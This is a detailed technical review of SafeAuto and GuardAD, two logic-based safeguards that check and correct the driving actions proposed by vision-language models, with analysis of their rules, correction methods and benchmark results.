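Giving the model's answer so much weight makes sense because most of the traffic rules forbid an action without determining which of the others to take. When Zhang and colleagues removed the model's answer from the network, the network's accuracy on BDD-X fell from 92.18% to 49.88%. Soft rules also limit the harm when the detector reports a light by mistake or reports one that belongs to another lane. But the facts have no confidence values, so the network can't distinguish a doubtful red light from a certain one, and the model's answer can outweigh either.

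### What the encoded rules allow

The example of a traffic rule in SafeAuto's abstract is "red light => stop". The red-light formula for BDD-X is weaker. It forbids only accelerating, passing on the left and yielding, so a car can keep its speed through the junction or turn left without violating it. The ban on yielding is hard to explain as traffic law. On DriveLM, a red light forbids only the answers "driving fast" and "driving very fast", so "driving with normal speed" is allowed.

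Other signals have stricter rules. A yellow left arrow requires the car to slow down or stop on BDD-X, and to stop or drive slowly on DriveLM. The list of facts for DriveLM includes stop signs, but no formula uses them, so driving fast past a stop sign breaks no rule. Pedestrian-crossing signs are also listed for both datasets but not used in any formula, so driving fast past one breaks no rule either.

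The paper doesn't explain why the red-light rule is so weak. It is probably weak because a driver doesn't have to stop for every red light in the camera's view. The light may be far away or control another lane, and California usually allows a right turn on red after a stop. A formula that required stopping would often contradict what the recorded drivers did. A stricter rule without this problem would need facts about the distance to the light and the lane it controls.

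This weakness affects SafeAuto's own example of a correction. In the overview figure, a car approaches a red light while its speed falls from 3.35 to 2.78 m/s. The model answers that the car is moving forward. The figure marks this answer as a violation of safety knowledge, and after the re-query the model answers that the car is slowing to a stop. But moving forward counts as "keep", which the red-light formula allows. Both "keep" and "stop" satisfy that formula, and the model's answer adds 10.51 in favour of "keep". Some other formula must therefore have tipped the result towards stopping, most likely the one about recent deceleration. (The figure may of course be only a sketch of the system.)

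If so, the correction depended on a human driver who was already braking for the light. When the model drives the car, the recent motion comes from its own earlier decisions, and if it has missed the light, it will not have slowed down. The formulas about recent motion would then favour carrying on. SafeAuto's open-loop results may therefore overstate how well its check would work on the road.

### Two forms of correction

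SafeAuto words its corrections differently for the two datasets. On BDD-X, the model answers in free text, so SafeAuto appends the network's conclusion, for example "The ego vehicle should stop", to the question about the car's action, and the model answers again. The appended sentence gives the action the network has selected without mentioning a red light or a broken rule, and the model only has to put that action into a sentence.

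Zhang and colleagues say this method makes it easier to turn the network's predicate back into a description of the action, and keeps the conversation continuous for the questions that follow. The model still has to explain the action and predict the control values, and it needs its own answer as a basis for both. The model could ignore the suggestion, but the paper doesn't report how often this happens.

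On DriveLM, SafeAuto ranks the answer options by the probability of the worlds they belong to, removes those it marks as incorrect, and has the model choose again. This combines masking with a re-query. Several options can remain because the lookup table treats some of them as the same action. For example, "going straight", "slightly steering to the left" and "slightly steering to the right" all count as straight, so the model can still choose among them. If only one option remains, the second answer is fixed in advance.

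Neither form requires the model to work out a safe action from a rule. This should make the correction rate c high, but c then depends mainly on whether the network chooses a good action. On BDD-X, the published formulas don't always favor a single action. If the light is red and the car was decelerating, they give the same total to slowing down, stopping, and pulling over and stopping. The sentence sent to the model depends on how SafeAuto breaks such ties, which the paper doesn't specify.

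### What the check adds to the rest of SafeAuto

SafeAuto also changes the model's training and its prompt. A new training loss for numbers gives partial credit for digits close to the right one and puts more weight on the leading digits. A retrieval step adds similar scenes from the training data to the prompt, two on BDD-X and one on DriveLM. In their summary for general readers, Zhang and colleagues credit the three innovations together with significantly improving safety. Their tests with parts of the system removed let readers separate the contributions.

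| Version | BDD-X: correct actions | BDD-X: violations | DriveLM: correct behaviour | DriveLM: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 61.75% | 11.64% | 60.58% | 1.03% |
| With new loss | 61.94% | 8.44% | 63.21% | 1.46% |
| With new loss and retrieval | 91.00% | 5.90% | 74.01% | 1.03% |
| With new loss, retrieval and rule check | 92.18% | 4.50% | 74.60% | 0.75% |

Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of the check. On BDD-X, it reduced violations from about 125 to 96 of the 2,123 answers, and about 25 more answers were correct. On DriveLM, violations fell from about 7 to 5 of 685, a difference too small to support any conclusion. Zhang and colleagues write that the check corrected many dangerous actions, but the net reduction across both datasets was about 32 violations. The check accounts for about a fifth of the total fall in violations on BDD-X, from 11.64% to 4.50%.

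On DriveLM, the check improved accuracy more when the model was weaker. Without retrieval, the check raised the share of correct answers from 63.21% to 66.86%, or about 25 more correct answers. With retrieval, it added only about 4. On BDD-X, the gain was about the same with retrieval (1.18 percentage points) as without it (1.03).

The facts about the scene were much more useful for retrieval than for checking. When Zhang and colleagues left them out of the search for similar scenes, accuracy on BDD-X fell from 91.00% to 59.91%. These facts include the car's recent motion, so the search may simply find scenes where the car moved in the same way and whose descriptions the model can copy.

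About three quarters of the violations on BDD-X remained after the check. The paper doesn't specify how it counts them. If it uses the checker's own facts and rules, undetected lights can't explain the remaining violations, because they wouldn't be counted. In that case, either the model's answer outweighed the rule in the network or the second answer also broke the rule. In the notation of the first section, and counting violations rather than unsafe actions, dc would be about 0.24 if the re-queries caused no new violations. This is low for a correction that supplies the answer, so the more likely explanation is that the network often didn't flag the violation.

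But some of the remaining violations may be correct answers. If the light for another lane is red and the recorded driver accelerates, the answer "accelerating" matches the driver's action but still breaks the formula. Judging the 4.50% would require knowing how often the drivers' own actions break the rules, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

A check can also lower accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues retrained the network with only the five most frequent facts about the scene and the car's motion, accuracy on BDD-X was 87.75%, compared with 91.00% without any check. If the retrieval step stayed the same, this network spoiled about 69 more answers than it fixed. With the ten most frequent facts, accuracy was 92.10%, almost the same as with all 20. The paper doesn't report which facts made the difference, but the result shows that a checker with too little information about the scene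 can make more wrong corrections than right ones.

### Whether corrected actions reach the controls

On BDD-X, the rule check left the control values almost unchanged. The root mean square error was 0.65 m/s for speed and 3.85 degrees for course, both with and without the check. The share of speed values within 0.5 m/s of the driver's rose from 88.79% to 88.84%, which is one more answer out of 2,123.

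This rules out a large overall effect, but it doesn't show whether the model adjusts its control values to match its corrected action. The check changed few answers, so even if 30 speed values had gone from exactly right to 0.9 m/s wrong, the rounded error could still be 0.65. The share of speed values within 0.5 m/s of the correct speed would reveal such a change, unless other values improved at the same time.

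The model also predicts the controls only for the next frame, when a car that has begun to brake is hardly slower than one that hasn't. In the overview figure, the predicted speed after the correction is 2.69 m/s. The car was moving at 2.78 m/s and had been losing about 0.09 m/s per frame, so continuing that trend would give the same speed even without the correction. To find out whether the model follows its correction, Zhang and colleagues would have to compare the control values before and after the re-query in the corrected cases alone.

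The effect of retrieval is better evidence, because retrieval changed many more answers. It made over 600 more action descriptions on BDD-X correct, but the speed error rose from 0.63 to 0.65 m/s, and the course error fell only from 3.89 to 3.85 degrees. If the control values depended strongly on the stated action, correcting so many descriptions should have helped more.

DriveLM tests a longer prediction, three seconds of movement, in which stopping instead of driving on usually changes a car's position by several metres. Without retrieval, the check made about 24 more speed answers correct, but the average distance between the predicted and driven paths stayed at 0.85 m. If each of those 24 predicted paths had moved just 0.3 m closer to the driven one, the average would have fallen by about 0.01 m, enough to change the rounded figure.

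Most of these paths may already have been right, with only the word for the speed wrong. The model receives the car's positions from the past three seconds and can extend them without relying on its own description. In that case, the check found errors only in the model's text. It would be worse for safety if the paths were wrong and stayed wrong. In either case, correcting the word didn't noticeably improve the predicted movement.

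### Using the check with another model

Zhang and colleagues claim SafeAuto is plug-and-play but tested it only with Video-LLaVA. Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues, who built GuardAD, call SafeAuto tightly coupled to one model, but when they ran it as a baseline on three others, all three had fewer accidents with it.

Even so, the rule check has to be adapted to each dataset and model. SafeAuto needed separate actions, formulas and forms of correction for BDD-X and DriveLM, even though the underlying model was the same. The network also contains a weight for each possible answer from the model, and the right value depends on how often that model is correct. Relearning the weights takes much less work than fine-tuning a language model, since the BDD-X network has only 35 of them, but it requires scenes with known correct actions and the new model's answers for those scenes. If a less accurate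 model used the weights learned for Video-LLaVA, its answers would count for more than they should, and more of its violations would pass the check.

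## GuardAD: how it tracks hazards and words its corrections

None of SafeAuto's formulas requires the car to give way to a pedestrian, and SafeAuto checks only a single moment, apart from the car's own recent motion. GuardAD, which Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, adds facts about other road users and combines them over several time steps. On BDD-X, SafeAuto corrects the model by giving it an action to put into words, while GuardAD describes the hazard and lets the model choose among the permitted actions.

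### Facts about other road users

GuardAD grounds each scene in four kinds of predicates.

| Kind | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the ego car does | The car accelerates |
| Environment | Signals, signs and similar conditions | The light is red |
| Presence of others | Which road users are in the scene | There is a cyclist |
| Motion of others | How those road users move | The cyclist is approaching |

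SafeAuto already uses the first two kinds. The other two are new, and distinguishing them matters because the car should respond differently to a cyclist waiting at the kerb than to one riding towards it.

If-then templates turn these facts into limits on what the car may do. For an approaching cyclist, a template could read

Cyclist(o) ∧ Approaching(o) ⇒ ¬Accelerate(ego)

where o stands for any road user, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". If both conditions are true of the same cyclist, "don't accelerate" becomes an active constraint. If the cyclist rides away, the second condition is false and the template has no effect.

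One template covers every cyclist in view, because the checker fills it in separately for each. This takes little computation as long as each rule refers to only one road user. *Counting Belief Propagation* (2012), a paper on faster calculation in networks of this type, reports that the size of the filled-in network can grow as dᶜ, where d is the number of objects and c is the largest number of objects in a single rule. With 20 road users, a rule about one of them produces 20 copies, but a rule about a pair, such as a pedestrian hidden by a van, produces up to 400.

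The motion predicates are harder to ground than a traffic light. To establish that a cyclist is approaching, a system normally has to recognise the same cyclist in at least two frames. If it mistakes a nearby cyclist in the second frame for a distant one in the first, it will report an approach that never happened. Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues list tracking road users among the parts they still want to improve, and warn that grounding errors can carry through to the final action.

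The GuardAD paper also acknowledges that its predicates and rules don't capture every bad decision by the ego car. For example, a car that enters an empty bend too fast runs no red light and endangers no other road user. Unless a template covers speed in bends, no constraint becomes active and the model's answer goes straight to the vehicle.

### Combining the last four steps

Like SafeAuto, GuardAD uses a Markov logic network, but it adds rules that link one time step to another, so it doesn't rely on each frame alone. An earlier paper, *Counting Belief Propagation*, describes such rules in "dynamic" Markov logic networks, where some weighted formulas hold within one time step and others connect successive steps. Its example of the second kind is that a smoker may quit smoking tomorrow.

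If Sₜ is the list of true and false predicates at time t, the network assigns a probability to each possible Sₜ given the n steps before it. In simplified notation, this is

P(Sₜ | Sₜ₋ₙ, …, Sₜ₋₁) = (1/Z) exp(Σ wᵣ φᵣ(Sₜ₋ₙ, …, Sₜ))

where φᵣ is 1 if temporal rule r holds over these steps and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights wᵣ and the constant Z work as in SafeAuto's formula. The formula is log-linear, which means that the logarithm of the probability is a sum of weights, apart from a constant. Several weak signs of danger can therefore add up to a strong one.

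The number n is the order of the network, and GuardAD uses n = 4. The driving model receives an observation history of length 2, so GuardAD can account for events that are no longer in the model's input. The time four steps cover depends on the frame rate. At two frames per second, they cover about two seconds, in which a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves 2.8 m. At ten frames per second, they cover 0.4 seconds and the pedestrian moves only 0.56 m, which is hard to distinguish from an error in the measured position.

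The GuardAD paper describes the case n = 1 as a first-order Markov network and puts SafeAuto in the same class. This comparison is loose because "first-order" has two meanings. In a Markov model, it means that each step depends directly only on the one before. In logic, it means that formulas can refer to objects through variables. Zhang and colleagues use first-order logic in SafeAuto, but none of their formulas links one time step to the next. The formulas include the car's past only as a summary, such as "was decelerating", and leave out the past of other road users.

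A model can also recognise a trend without a long window. *Taming Reasoning in Temporal Probabilistic Relational Models* (2019) works with a first-order model, whose rules reach back at most one step, but its queries use all the evidence since the first time step. Each state carries forward what earlier observations implied, so old evidence still affects the current state.

### A pedestrian nearing the lane

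Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the road while the car approaches, and the driving model proposes to keep accelerating. A single-frame rule requires the car to stop if a pedestrian is in its lane. The pedestrian is 2.5 m from the lane in the first frame and still 1.0 m away in the fourth, so this rule never applies.

Another predicate, H, means "the pedestrian is about to enter the lane". The rules and weights in this example are invented. For each of the last four frames, a rule with weight 0.8 links movement towards the lane to H. Another rule, with weight 2, favours "not H", since most pedestrians near a road stay off it. To keep the example simple, the window includes the current frame, and "don't accelerate" becomes an active constraint once the probability of H exceeds 50%.

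| Frame | Distance from the lane | Weight for H | Weight for "not H" | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 m | 0.8 | 2 | 23.1% |
| 2 | 2.0 m | 1.6 | 2 | 40.1% |
| 3 | 1.5 m | 2.4 | 2 | 59.9% |
| 4 | 1.0 m | 3.2 | 2 | 76.9% |

The constraint becomes active in the third frame, when the pedestrian is still 1.5 m from the lane. With a window of one frame and the same weights, the probability would stay at 23.1% throughout, and the checker would miss the trend.

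A single-frame rule with a larger weight could catch this pedestrian, but it would also react to every apparent step towards the road. If the detector wrongly reports such a step in 20% of frames for a pedestrian who is standing still, a single-frame rule would raise a false alarm in 20% of frames. If the errors are independent, at least three of four frames would be wrong only 2.7% of the time. Real detection errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, so the benefit of using several frames would be smaller.

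The window delays the alarm by two frames in this example, and it helps little when a child runs out from behind a parked van, because there is no earlier approach to detect. If the pedestrian walks to the kerb and waits there for four frames, the window no longer contains any movement, so the probability of H falls to 11.9% even though the pedestrian is now closer to the lane. A separate rule about distance could prevent this. Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues describe their safety state as evolving, so GuardAD may also carry an inferred hazard from one window into the next, which would keep the constraint active for longer.

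### Whether the current frame counts

The table above includes the current frame, but in GuardAD's formula as written, the network infers the state at t only from evidence at steps t − n to t − 1. *Taming Reasoning in Temporal Probabilistic Relational Models* distinguishes filtering, which estimates the present state from evidence that includes the present, from prediction, which estimates a state later than the last evidence. Read literally, GuardAD's formula describes prediction. SafeAuto doesn't have this problem, because Zhang and colleagues use the predicates detected in the current scene as evidence.

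For a gradual hazard, leaving out the current frame only delays the alarm. The pedestrian in the example would trigger the constraint in the fourth frame instead of the third. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) and two frames per second, the car travels 7.5 m during this delay. The omission matters more for a hazard that first appears at t. If a light has just turned red, it was still yellow in all the evidence the network receives.

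On a more favourable reading, which is probably correct, current facts activate constraints directly through the if-then templates, and the temporal rules only add hazards that one frame can't reveal. A safeguard that ignored the current frame would be a strange design. With n = 1, it would judge every action by the previous frame alone, yet Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues report that GuardAD still outperformed SafeAuto at that setting. This result isn't conclusive, because successive frames are often nearly identical, and the equations don't show which reading is correct.

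### How the rules get their weights

The main text of the GuardAD paper doesn't explain how the weights are set. In the example, they determine how much evidence it takes to activate the constraint. If each frame's weight is 0.5 instead of 0.8, four frames of approach bring the probability only to 50%, and the constraint never becomes active. Two frames are enough at a weight of 1.2, and one is enough at 2.1, where an isolated detection error can therefore activate the constraint.

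GuardAD's developers could learn the weights from data, as Zhang and colleagues did for SafeAuto, but they would need sequences that show how a hazard developed, and ordinary driving data contains few of these. Setting the weights by hand would require no data and would make it easier to move the safeguard to another driving model, because nobody would have to estimate how reliable that model's answers are. But the values would then depend on the developers' judgement of how many steps towards the road should count as a warning.

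If the developers learned or adjusted the weights on scenes similar to those in their benchmark of accident scenes, GuardAD may do less well on other roads than it did in testing. They did compare different values of n on that benchmark, and n = 4 gave the best results.

### When an answer breaks a constraint

GuardAD maps the model's answer to an action predicate and compares it with each active constraint. If the action violates any of them, GuardAD sets the indicator δ to 1.

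GuardAD's test counts a violation however reliable the model has been, whereas SafeAuto's network gives weight to the model's own answer, so the answer of a model that is usually right can outweigh the red-light rule. In GuardAD, uncertainty can still influence which hazards the temporal rules infer, but the proposed action can't outweigh a constraint once it is active.

The drawback is that a single false constraint is enough to trigger a correction. With a 2.7% chance of a false alarm for each pedestrian, as calculated above, a crossing with 20 people standing still would produce at least one false constraint 42% of the time, again assuming independent errors. A proposal to stop would pass anyway, but the checker would flag a proposal to accelerate. False alarms would be most frequent on busy streets, where the added predicates are also most useful.

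### From a constraint to a sentence

If δ = 1, a prompt generator (GPT-4o with a fixed template) turns the violation into text. In the red-light example from the first section, one sentence identifies the red light and the next limits the model to stopping or decelerating. This is more informative than the notices in the 2023 highway system and PlanAgent, which didn't identify the hazard. GuardAD's model doesn't have to work out what the rule requires, but it still has to choose between stopping and slowing down, and information about the scene can help it choose.

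This step may not need a language model. A few lines of ordinary code could insert "red light" and "stop or decelerate" into a fixed sentence, faster and without the risk of inventing a hazard. GPT-4o may write clearer sentences when several constraints are active or a hazard is hard to name. Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues tried three other models as the generator and found that GPT-4o worked best, which suggests that the template doesn't fully determine the wording. They list the dependence on an external generator as a limitation. A mistake in the generated sentence, such as including an action that the constraint forbids, could also mislead the driving model.

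GuardAD then queries the driving model again with this text added and everything else unchanged, including the settings for decoding, the procedure that selects words from the model's probabilities. If decoding always takes the most probable word, the same input gives the same answer, so any change must come from the added text. If it draws words at random, the answer might have changed even without the correction, so an experiment would have to repeat the original question as a control.

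### No test of the second answer

GuardAD doesn't check the model's answer to the re-query, and the paper describes no fallback action. The constraints therefore determine when GuardAD re-queries the model, but they don't limit the car's final action.

The model's second answer may repeat the forbidden action, perhaps in different words, or it may follow the correction but choose another dangerous action. For example, a model instructed not to accelerate because of a pedestrian on the right might choose to move into the left lane, where another car is overtaking. In both cases, GuardAD passes on the second answer as the revised action.

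SafeAuto also depends on how the model responds. Zhang and colleagues write that its network can "override unsafe suggestions", but the network changes only the question put to the model. By contrast, the 2023 design by Wang and colleagues could fall back on braking.

In the made-up example from the first section, 88 unsafe proposals stayed unsafe, 48 of them because the second answer failed. A second test could catch some of these 48. Suppose 30 of them repeat the forbidden action. A test with the same constraints would flag all 30, as long as it maps the new wording to the same predicate. Suppose the other 18 are new dangerous actions and half of them violate an active constraint. The test would then flag 9 more, for a total of 39. If braking instead is safe in 90% of these cases, it prevents about 35 unsafe actions, and the number of unsafe proposals that stay unsafe falls from 88 to 53.

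Such a test would take little extra work, since the constraints are already available and only the new answer needs grounding. Asking the model a third time is less promising. If it always picks the most probable word, the same prompt will produce the same answer, so the safeguard would have to change the prompt, for instance by adding the constraint that the second answer broke.

One argument for leaving out the second test is that the model can then repeat its first, correct answer despite a correction based on a false constraint, such as when the detector has mistaken a reflection for a pedestrian. A second test followed by braking would stop the car. Whether leaving the test out does more good than harm depends on whether the model resists mainly false corrections or correct ones too. Researchers would have to compare how often its second answers violate true and false constraints.

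In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to train a guardrail that corrects risky actions to safe ones. They tested it in simulated driving, among other settings. Like GuardAD, their guardrail is model-agnostic, but it has to learn how to recover from danger, whereas GuardAD leaves that task to the driving model.

Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues built versions of GuardAD that replaced the re-query with either a fixed cautious action or masking. They didn't test a version that re-queries the model first and brakes only if the second answer also fails.

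## GuardAD: what its experiments show

GuardAD's experiments are unusually useful for judging correction by text because they compare the full system with versions that stop the car or mask the forbidden actions. All the versions use the same checker and differ only in what happens after it flags an answer. The tests of SafeAuto and PlanAgent include no such comparison. Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on recorded accidents. They also tested the full system on ordinary driving questions, in a simulator, and on recordings of a human driver in a laboratory.

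### Accident videos without a driving question

*VRU-Accident* (Kim, Abdelrahman and Abdel-Aty, 2025) collects 1,000 dashcam videos of accidents and near-accidents involving vulnerable road users (VRUs), 730 with pedestrians and 270 with cyclists. Each video comes with six multiple-choice questions, on the weather and light, the surroundings, the road layout, the type of accident, its cause, and how it could have been prevented. The best of 17 models answered 66.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 94.7% for human experts.

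None of the questions is about what the car should do next, so GuardAD had to define its own measure of safety. This measure, the accident rate, is the share of cases in which a language model (either GPT-4o or Qwen-3) judges that the driving model's answer would result in an accident.

The recording ends the same way whatever the driving model answers, so the judge has to infer what each answer would have led to. Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, and the model's answer is to brake to a stop. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 14 m, so it stops in time if it brakes at once, but if it starts half a second later, it travels another 7 m first and hits the pedestrian. The model's answer is the same in both cases, so the judge has to guess whether the car would have stopped in time.

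Some of the accidents may also be beyond the driving model's control. Kim and colleagues report that models often confuse the filming car with surrounding vehicles when identifying the type of accident. This suggests that in some videos another vehicle hits the pedestrian or cyclist, in which case no answer from the driving model would have helped.

### What the two judges found

The rates below are averages over ten runs.

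| Driving model | Judge | No safeguard | SafeAuto | GuardAD | Relative reduction with GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM | GPT-4o | 64.13% | 56.14% | 35.61% | 44% |
| DriveLM | Qwen-3 | 81.28% | 61.89% | 32.80% | 60% |
| Dolphins | GPT-4o | 89.33% | 67.17% | 32.50% | 64% |
| Dolphins | Qwen-3 | 92.35% | 75.55% | 41.44% | 55% |
| EM-VLM4AD | GPT-4o | 53.92% | 50.01% | 43.05% | 20% |
| EM-VLM4AD | Qwen-3 | 56.33% | 52.78% | 49.09% | 13% |

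Without a safeguard, the judges differ by 17 points on DriveLM but by only 2 to 3 points on the other two models, so Qwen-3 isn't stricter by a fixed amount. With GuardAD, Qwen-3 is about 3 points more lenient than the other judge on DriveLM but 9 points stricter on Dolphins. The size of GuardAD's effect and which model benefits most therefore both depend on the judge.

The standard deviations in the paper are much smaller, at 0.20 points or less. They measure how much the rate varied when the team repeated the experiment, so they don't measure whether a judge is right. They also leave out the uncertainty from using only 1,000 videos, which is about 3 points in either direction for a rate of 35.61%. GuardAD's reductions are larger than this for all three models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. A bias shared by both judges is harder to rule out, and the main text reports no comparison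 with human verdicts.

GPT-4o both judges the answers and words GuardAD's corrections, so it might score answers higher when they repeat its own phrases. The results don't fit this pattern well, since the effect was smaller with Qwen-3 as judge than with GPT-4o for Dolphins and EM-VLM4AD, but much larger for DriveLM. However, both judges may give higher scores to any answer that mentions the hazard and promises caution.

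SafeAuto reduced the rate less than GuardAD did for every model. The benchmark is a poor fit for SafeAuto, because every accident involves a pedestrian or a cyclist, and SafeAuto's formulas don't cover either. The main text of the GuardAD paper doesn't specify whether the other models used all of SafeAuto or only its rule check. Two safeguards designed for robots, RoboFactory and Code-as-Monitor, reduced the GPT-judged rate by at most 5 points.

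### Why the effect differs between models

Without a safeguard, GPT-4o judged Dolphins the most dangerous of the three models and EM-VLM4AD the safest. GuardAD reversed this order, so a model's accident rate without the safeguard is a poor predictor of its safety with it.

The difference may come from how well the models follow instructions. *Bench2ADVLM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Dolphins as tuned to follow instructions in context and interact with people, and EM-VLM4AD as a lightweight model designed to answer questions efficiently. A model tuned to follow instructions should be more likely to act on an added sentence.

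For Dolphins, the product dc of the detection and correction rates (defined in the first section) is at least 56.83 / 89.33, or 64%, by GPT-4o's verdicts. Neither rate can be smaller than the product, so GuardAD flagged at least 64% of the unsafe answers, and Dolphins corrected at least 64% of those. For EM-VLM4AD, the corresponding minimum is only 20%. The model may ignore corrections, or GuardAD may have trouble mapping the model's answers to predicates and so flag too few of them. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because they cover only three models and don't include a count of flagged answers.

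### Stopping, masking or asking again

The ablation, which compares GuardAD with the stopping and masking versions, gives more detail on DriveLM. The DriveLM task scores are the judges' grades for answer quality.

| Response to a flagged answer | Accidents (GPT-4o) | Accidents (Qwen-3) | Task score (GPT-4o) | Task score (Qwen-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 64.13% | 81.28% | 42.42 | 17.99 |
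| Forced cautious action | 28.74% | 30.17% | 38.16 | 14.56 |
| Masking | 40.26% | 46.52% | 51.24 | 38.16 |
| Re-query | 35.61% | 32.80% | 52.21 | 42.36 |

Forcing a cautious action gave the lowest accident rate by both verdicts, so it is a better choice than asking the model again if the only goal is to avoid these accidents.

Together, the first and last rows show roughly how often DriveLM's second answers were safe. The forced action lowered the GPT-judged rate by 35.39 points. It can only change answers that GuardAD has flagged, so GuardAD must have flagged unsafe answers in at least 35.39% of all cases. Re-querying lowered the rate by 28.52 points. If false alarms did no harm, the correction rate c is therefore at most 28.52 / 35.39, or 81%. It would be lower if GuardAD flagged more unsafe answers and stopping failed to prevent some of the accidents. If GuardAD flagged every unsafe answer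 (64.13% of all cases), c would be 28.52 / 64.13, or 44%.

The same calculation with Qwen-3's verdicts puts c between 60% and 95%. These ranges are wide, but they show that DriveLM often gave a safer answer when asked again, as far as the judges could tell. Counting the flagged answers would have given an exact value for c.

Masking did worse than re-querying, by 4.65 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 13.72 with Qwen-3. This is surprising, because a masked action always satisfies the active constraints, whereas DriveLM's second answer may break them again. The constraints must therefore allow actions that the judges rate as dangerous. For example, if a rule forbids only accelerating, masking can still leave the car heading towards a cyclist at the same speed. With GPT-4o as the judge, the masked action led to an accident and the forced one didn't in at least 11.5% of cases.

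Re-querying may do better because the corrective prompt names the hazard, so the model can choose a more cautious action than the rule requires. That would be an advantage of text over masking. But the prompt might also make the model more cautious in general, whatever hazard it names, or make the model's answer sound safer to a judge. To distinguish these explanations, the team could have re-queried DriveLM with a fixed warning that mentions no hazard, and given the judges only the action predicate instead of the full answer.

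### What the task score measures

Tianyuan Zhang and colleagues reject the forced cautious action as too conservative and harmful to the driving task, because its task score was lower than the unguarded model's. This is plausible for real traffic, where a car that stops too often blocks the road and risks being hit from behind. But the recordings contain no route to complete and no traffic that reacts, so a judge can't observe either problem. The score may have dropped only because a bare "stop" is a poor answer to a question about the scene. Running this version in a simulator would show how often the extra stops block traffic or cause collisions.

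Re-querying could also raise the task score simply because the corrective prompt gives away part of the answer. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, gave the VRU-Accident questions to four vision-language models with and without the videos. The models averaged 62.6% with the videos and 46.9% without, when guessing would give 25%, so more than half of their advantage over guessing came from the text alone. A corrective prompt adds to that text. If it mentions an approaching cyclist and recommends slowing down, it gives away part of the answer to a question about the type of accident or how to prevent it.

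The masking result limits how much of the gain from re-querying can be due to hints in the text. Masking adds no text to the model's input but still raised the GPT-judged score by 8.82 points, compared with 9.79 for re-querying. Most of the gain must come from something else, probably that the judge gives safer actions higher scores. When Qwen-3 was the judge, re-querying led masking by 4.20 points, so hints could explain more of the gain.

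GuardAD also raised the three models' scores on the ordinary driving questions of the DriveLM benchmark, by 2 to 4 points when GPT judged the answers and by 2 to 5 when Qwen did. This is the paper's best evidence on false alarms, because most answers about ordinary scenes should need no safety correction. If GuardAD had often spoiled good answers, the average scores would probably have fallen. But an average can rise while a few answers become dangerous, and the main text gives no accident rate for this benchmark. The rates of false alarms (f) and of the harm they do (h) remain unknown.

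### Which failures remain

GPT-4o's verdicts on DriveLM are broken down by type of failure. The counts add up to the total expected from ten runs over 1,000 videos.

| Type of failure | No safeguard | SafeAuto | GuardAD | Change with GuardAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a traffic rule | 1,395 | 617 | 369 | −74% |
| Sudden appearance or movement of others | 1,316 | 1,178 | 451 | −66% |
| Bad decision by the ego car | 1,302 | 1,363 | 1,055 | −19% |
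| Other | 2,400 | 2,456 | 1,685 | −30% |
| Total | 6,413 | 5,614 | 3,560 | −44% |

These results match what the two checkers can represent. SafeAuto more than halved rule violations but prevented few accidents caused by others, while GuardAD reduced both. The third row covers unsafe actions that break no explicit rule and have no sudden trigger, so there is often no constraint to activate.

A second ablation supports this reading. With only the predicates about rules and the ego car, GuardAD's GPT-judged accident rate for DriveLM was 48.32%. With only those about other road users, it was 53.47%. These reductions of 15.81 and 10.66 points add up to 26.47, close to the full system's 28.52. The two groups of predicates therefore seem to catch mostly different accidents.

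GuardAD's equations don't make clear whether it uses the current frame. Its 66% reduction in failures from sudden movements suggests that it does, because a reduction that large would be hard to achieve from past frames alone. But many of the "sudden" movements may have had visible early signs in earlier frames.

The changes by type are net figures, so they don't show how often a correction worked. Each accident counts under only one type, and a rule violation takes priority over the rest. If the corrected car stops for a red light but then hits a cyclist while turning, the case moves from rule violations to another type. This may be why SafeAuto has slightly higher counts for the last two types than the unguarded model.

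Nearly half of the remaining failures are in the "other" category, which includes grounding errors, ambiguous instructions and misread answers. The unguarded model had 2,400 failures in this category, even though it has no safeguard that could make grounding errors. The category must therefore include many failures that GuardAD didn't cause, and the counts don't show how much improving perception would help.

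### Closed-loop driving in CARLA

The closed-loop test used Bench2ADVLM, an earlier benchmark with the same lead author. It connects driving language models to the CARLA simulator through a second, general-purpose model, which converts answers such as "keep going straight" into values for steering, throttle and brake. A route counts as a success only if the car completes it without any violation.

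With GuardAD, DriveLM's success rate rose from 8.46% to 12.32%. This is a gain of 3.86 percentage points, which the abstract reports as a 45.60% improvement relative to the low starting value. The abstract's 32.07% reduction in accident rate is an average difference in percentage points, so the two figures aren't comparable. With GuardAD, the car still failed on almost 88% of the routes.

The benchmark has 220 standard routes and 220 modified versions that are more dangerous. To create the dangerous versions, the system prompts the driving model to describe the scene, predict what might happen next and choose an action. A general-purpose model then combines these outputs into a description of a threatening scene. The starting success rate of 8.46% matches the published result for DriveLM on these dangerous routes, with the language model LLaMA-3-8B choosing from a fixed list of control values.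 If GuardAD's test used the same setup, the success rates correspond to about 19 and 27 of 220 routes.

In the Bench2ADVLM paper, Zhang and colleagues averaged their results over ten runs, and the variation between runs was well below 3.86 points. GuardAD's gain is therefore probably more than random variation between runs, if its test also used repeated runs. It's less certain that the gain would hold on other routes. In two independent samples of 220 routes, a difference at least as large as that between 19 and 27 successes would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Testing both versions on the same routes makes the comparison more precise, but judging how much more would require the results for each route.

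Changes unrelated to safety rules had effects of a similar size. On the dangerous routes, replacing LLaMA-3-8B with LLaVA-1.5-13B lowered DriveLM's success rate from 8.46% to 4.35%. On the standard routes, letting DriveLM add a speed to its answers, such as "with speed = 0.5", raised the rate from 9.09% to 12.52%. Vague answers seem hard to convert into good control values. GuardAD's corrections may therefore have helped partly by producing clearer answers, such as "stop", that the second model converts more reliably.

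This setup also avoids the problem that a model can change its answer without changing its trajectory. Bench2ADVLM computes the controls from the text of the answer, so correcting the answer can directly change how the car moves. The result is encouraging for systems that work this way, but it doesn't show that corrections would work for a model that generates its own trajectory.

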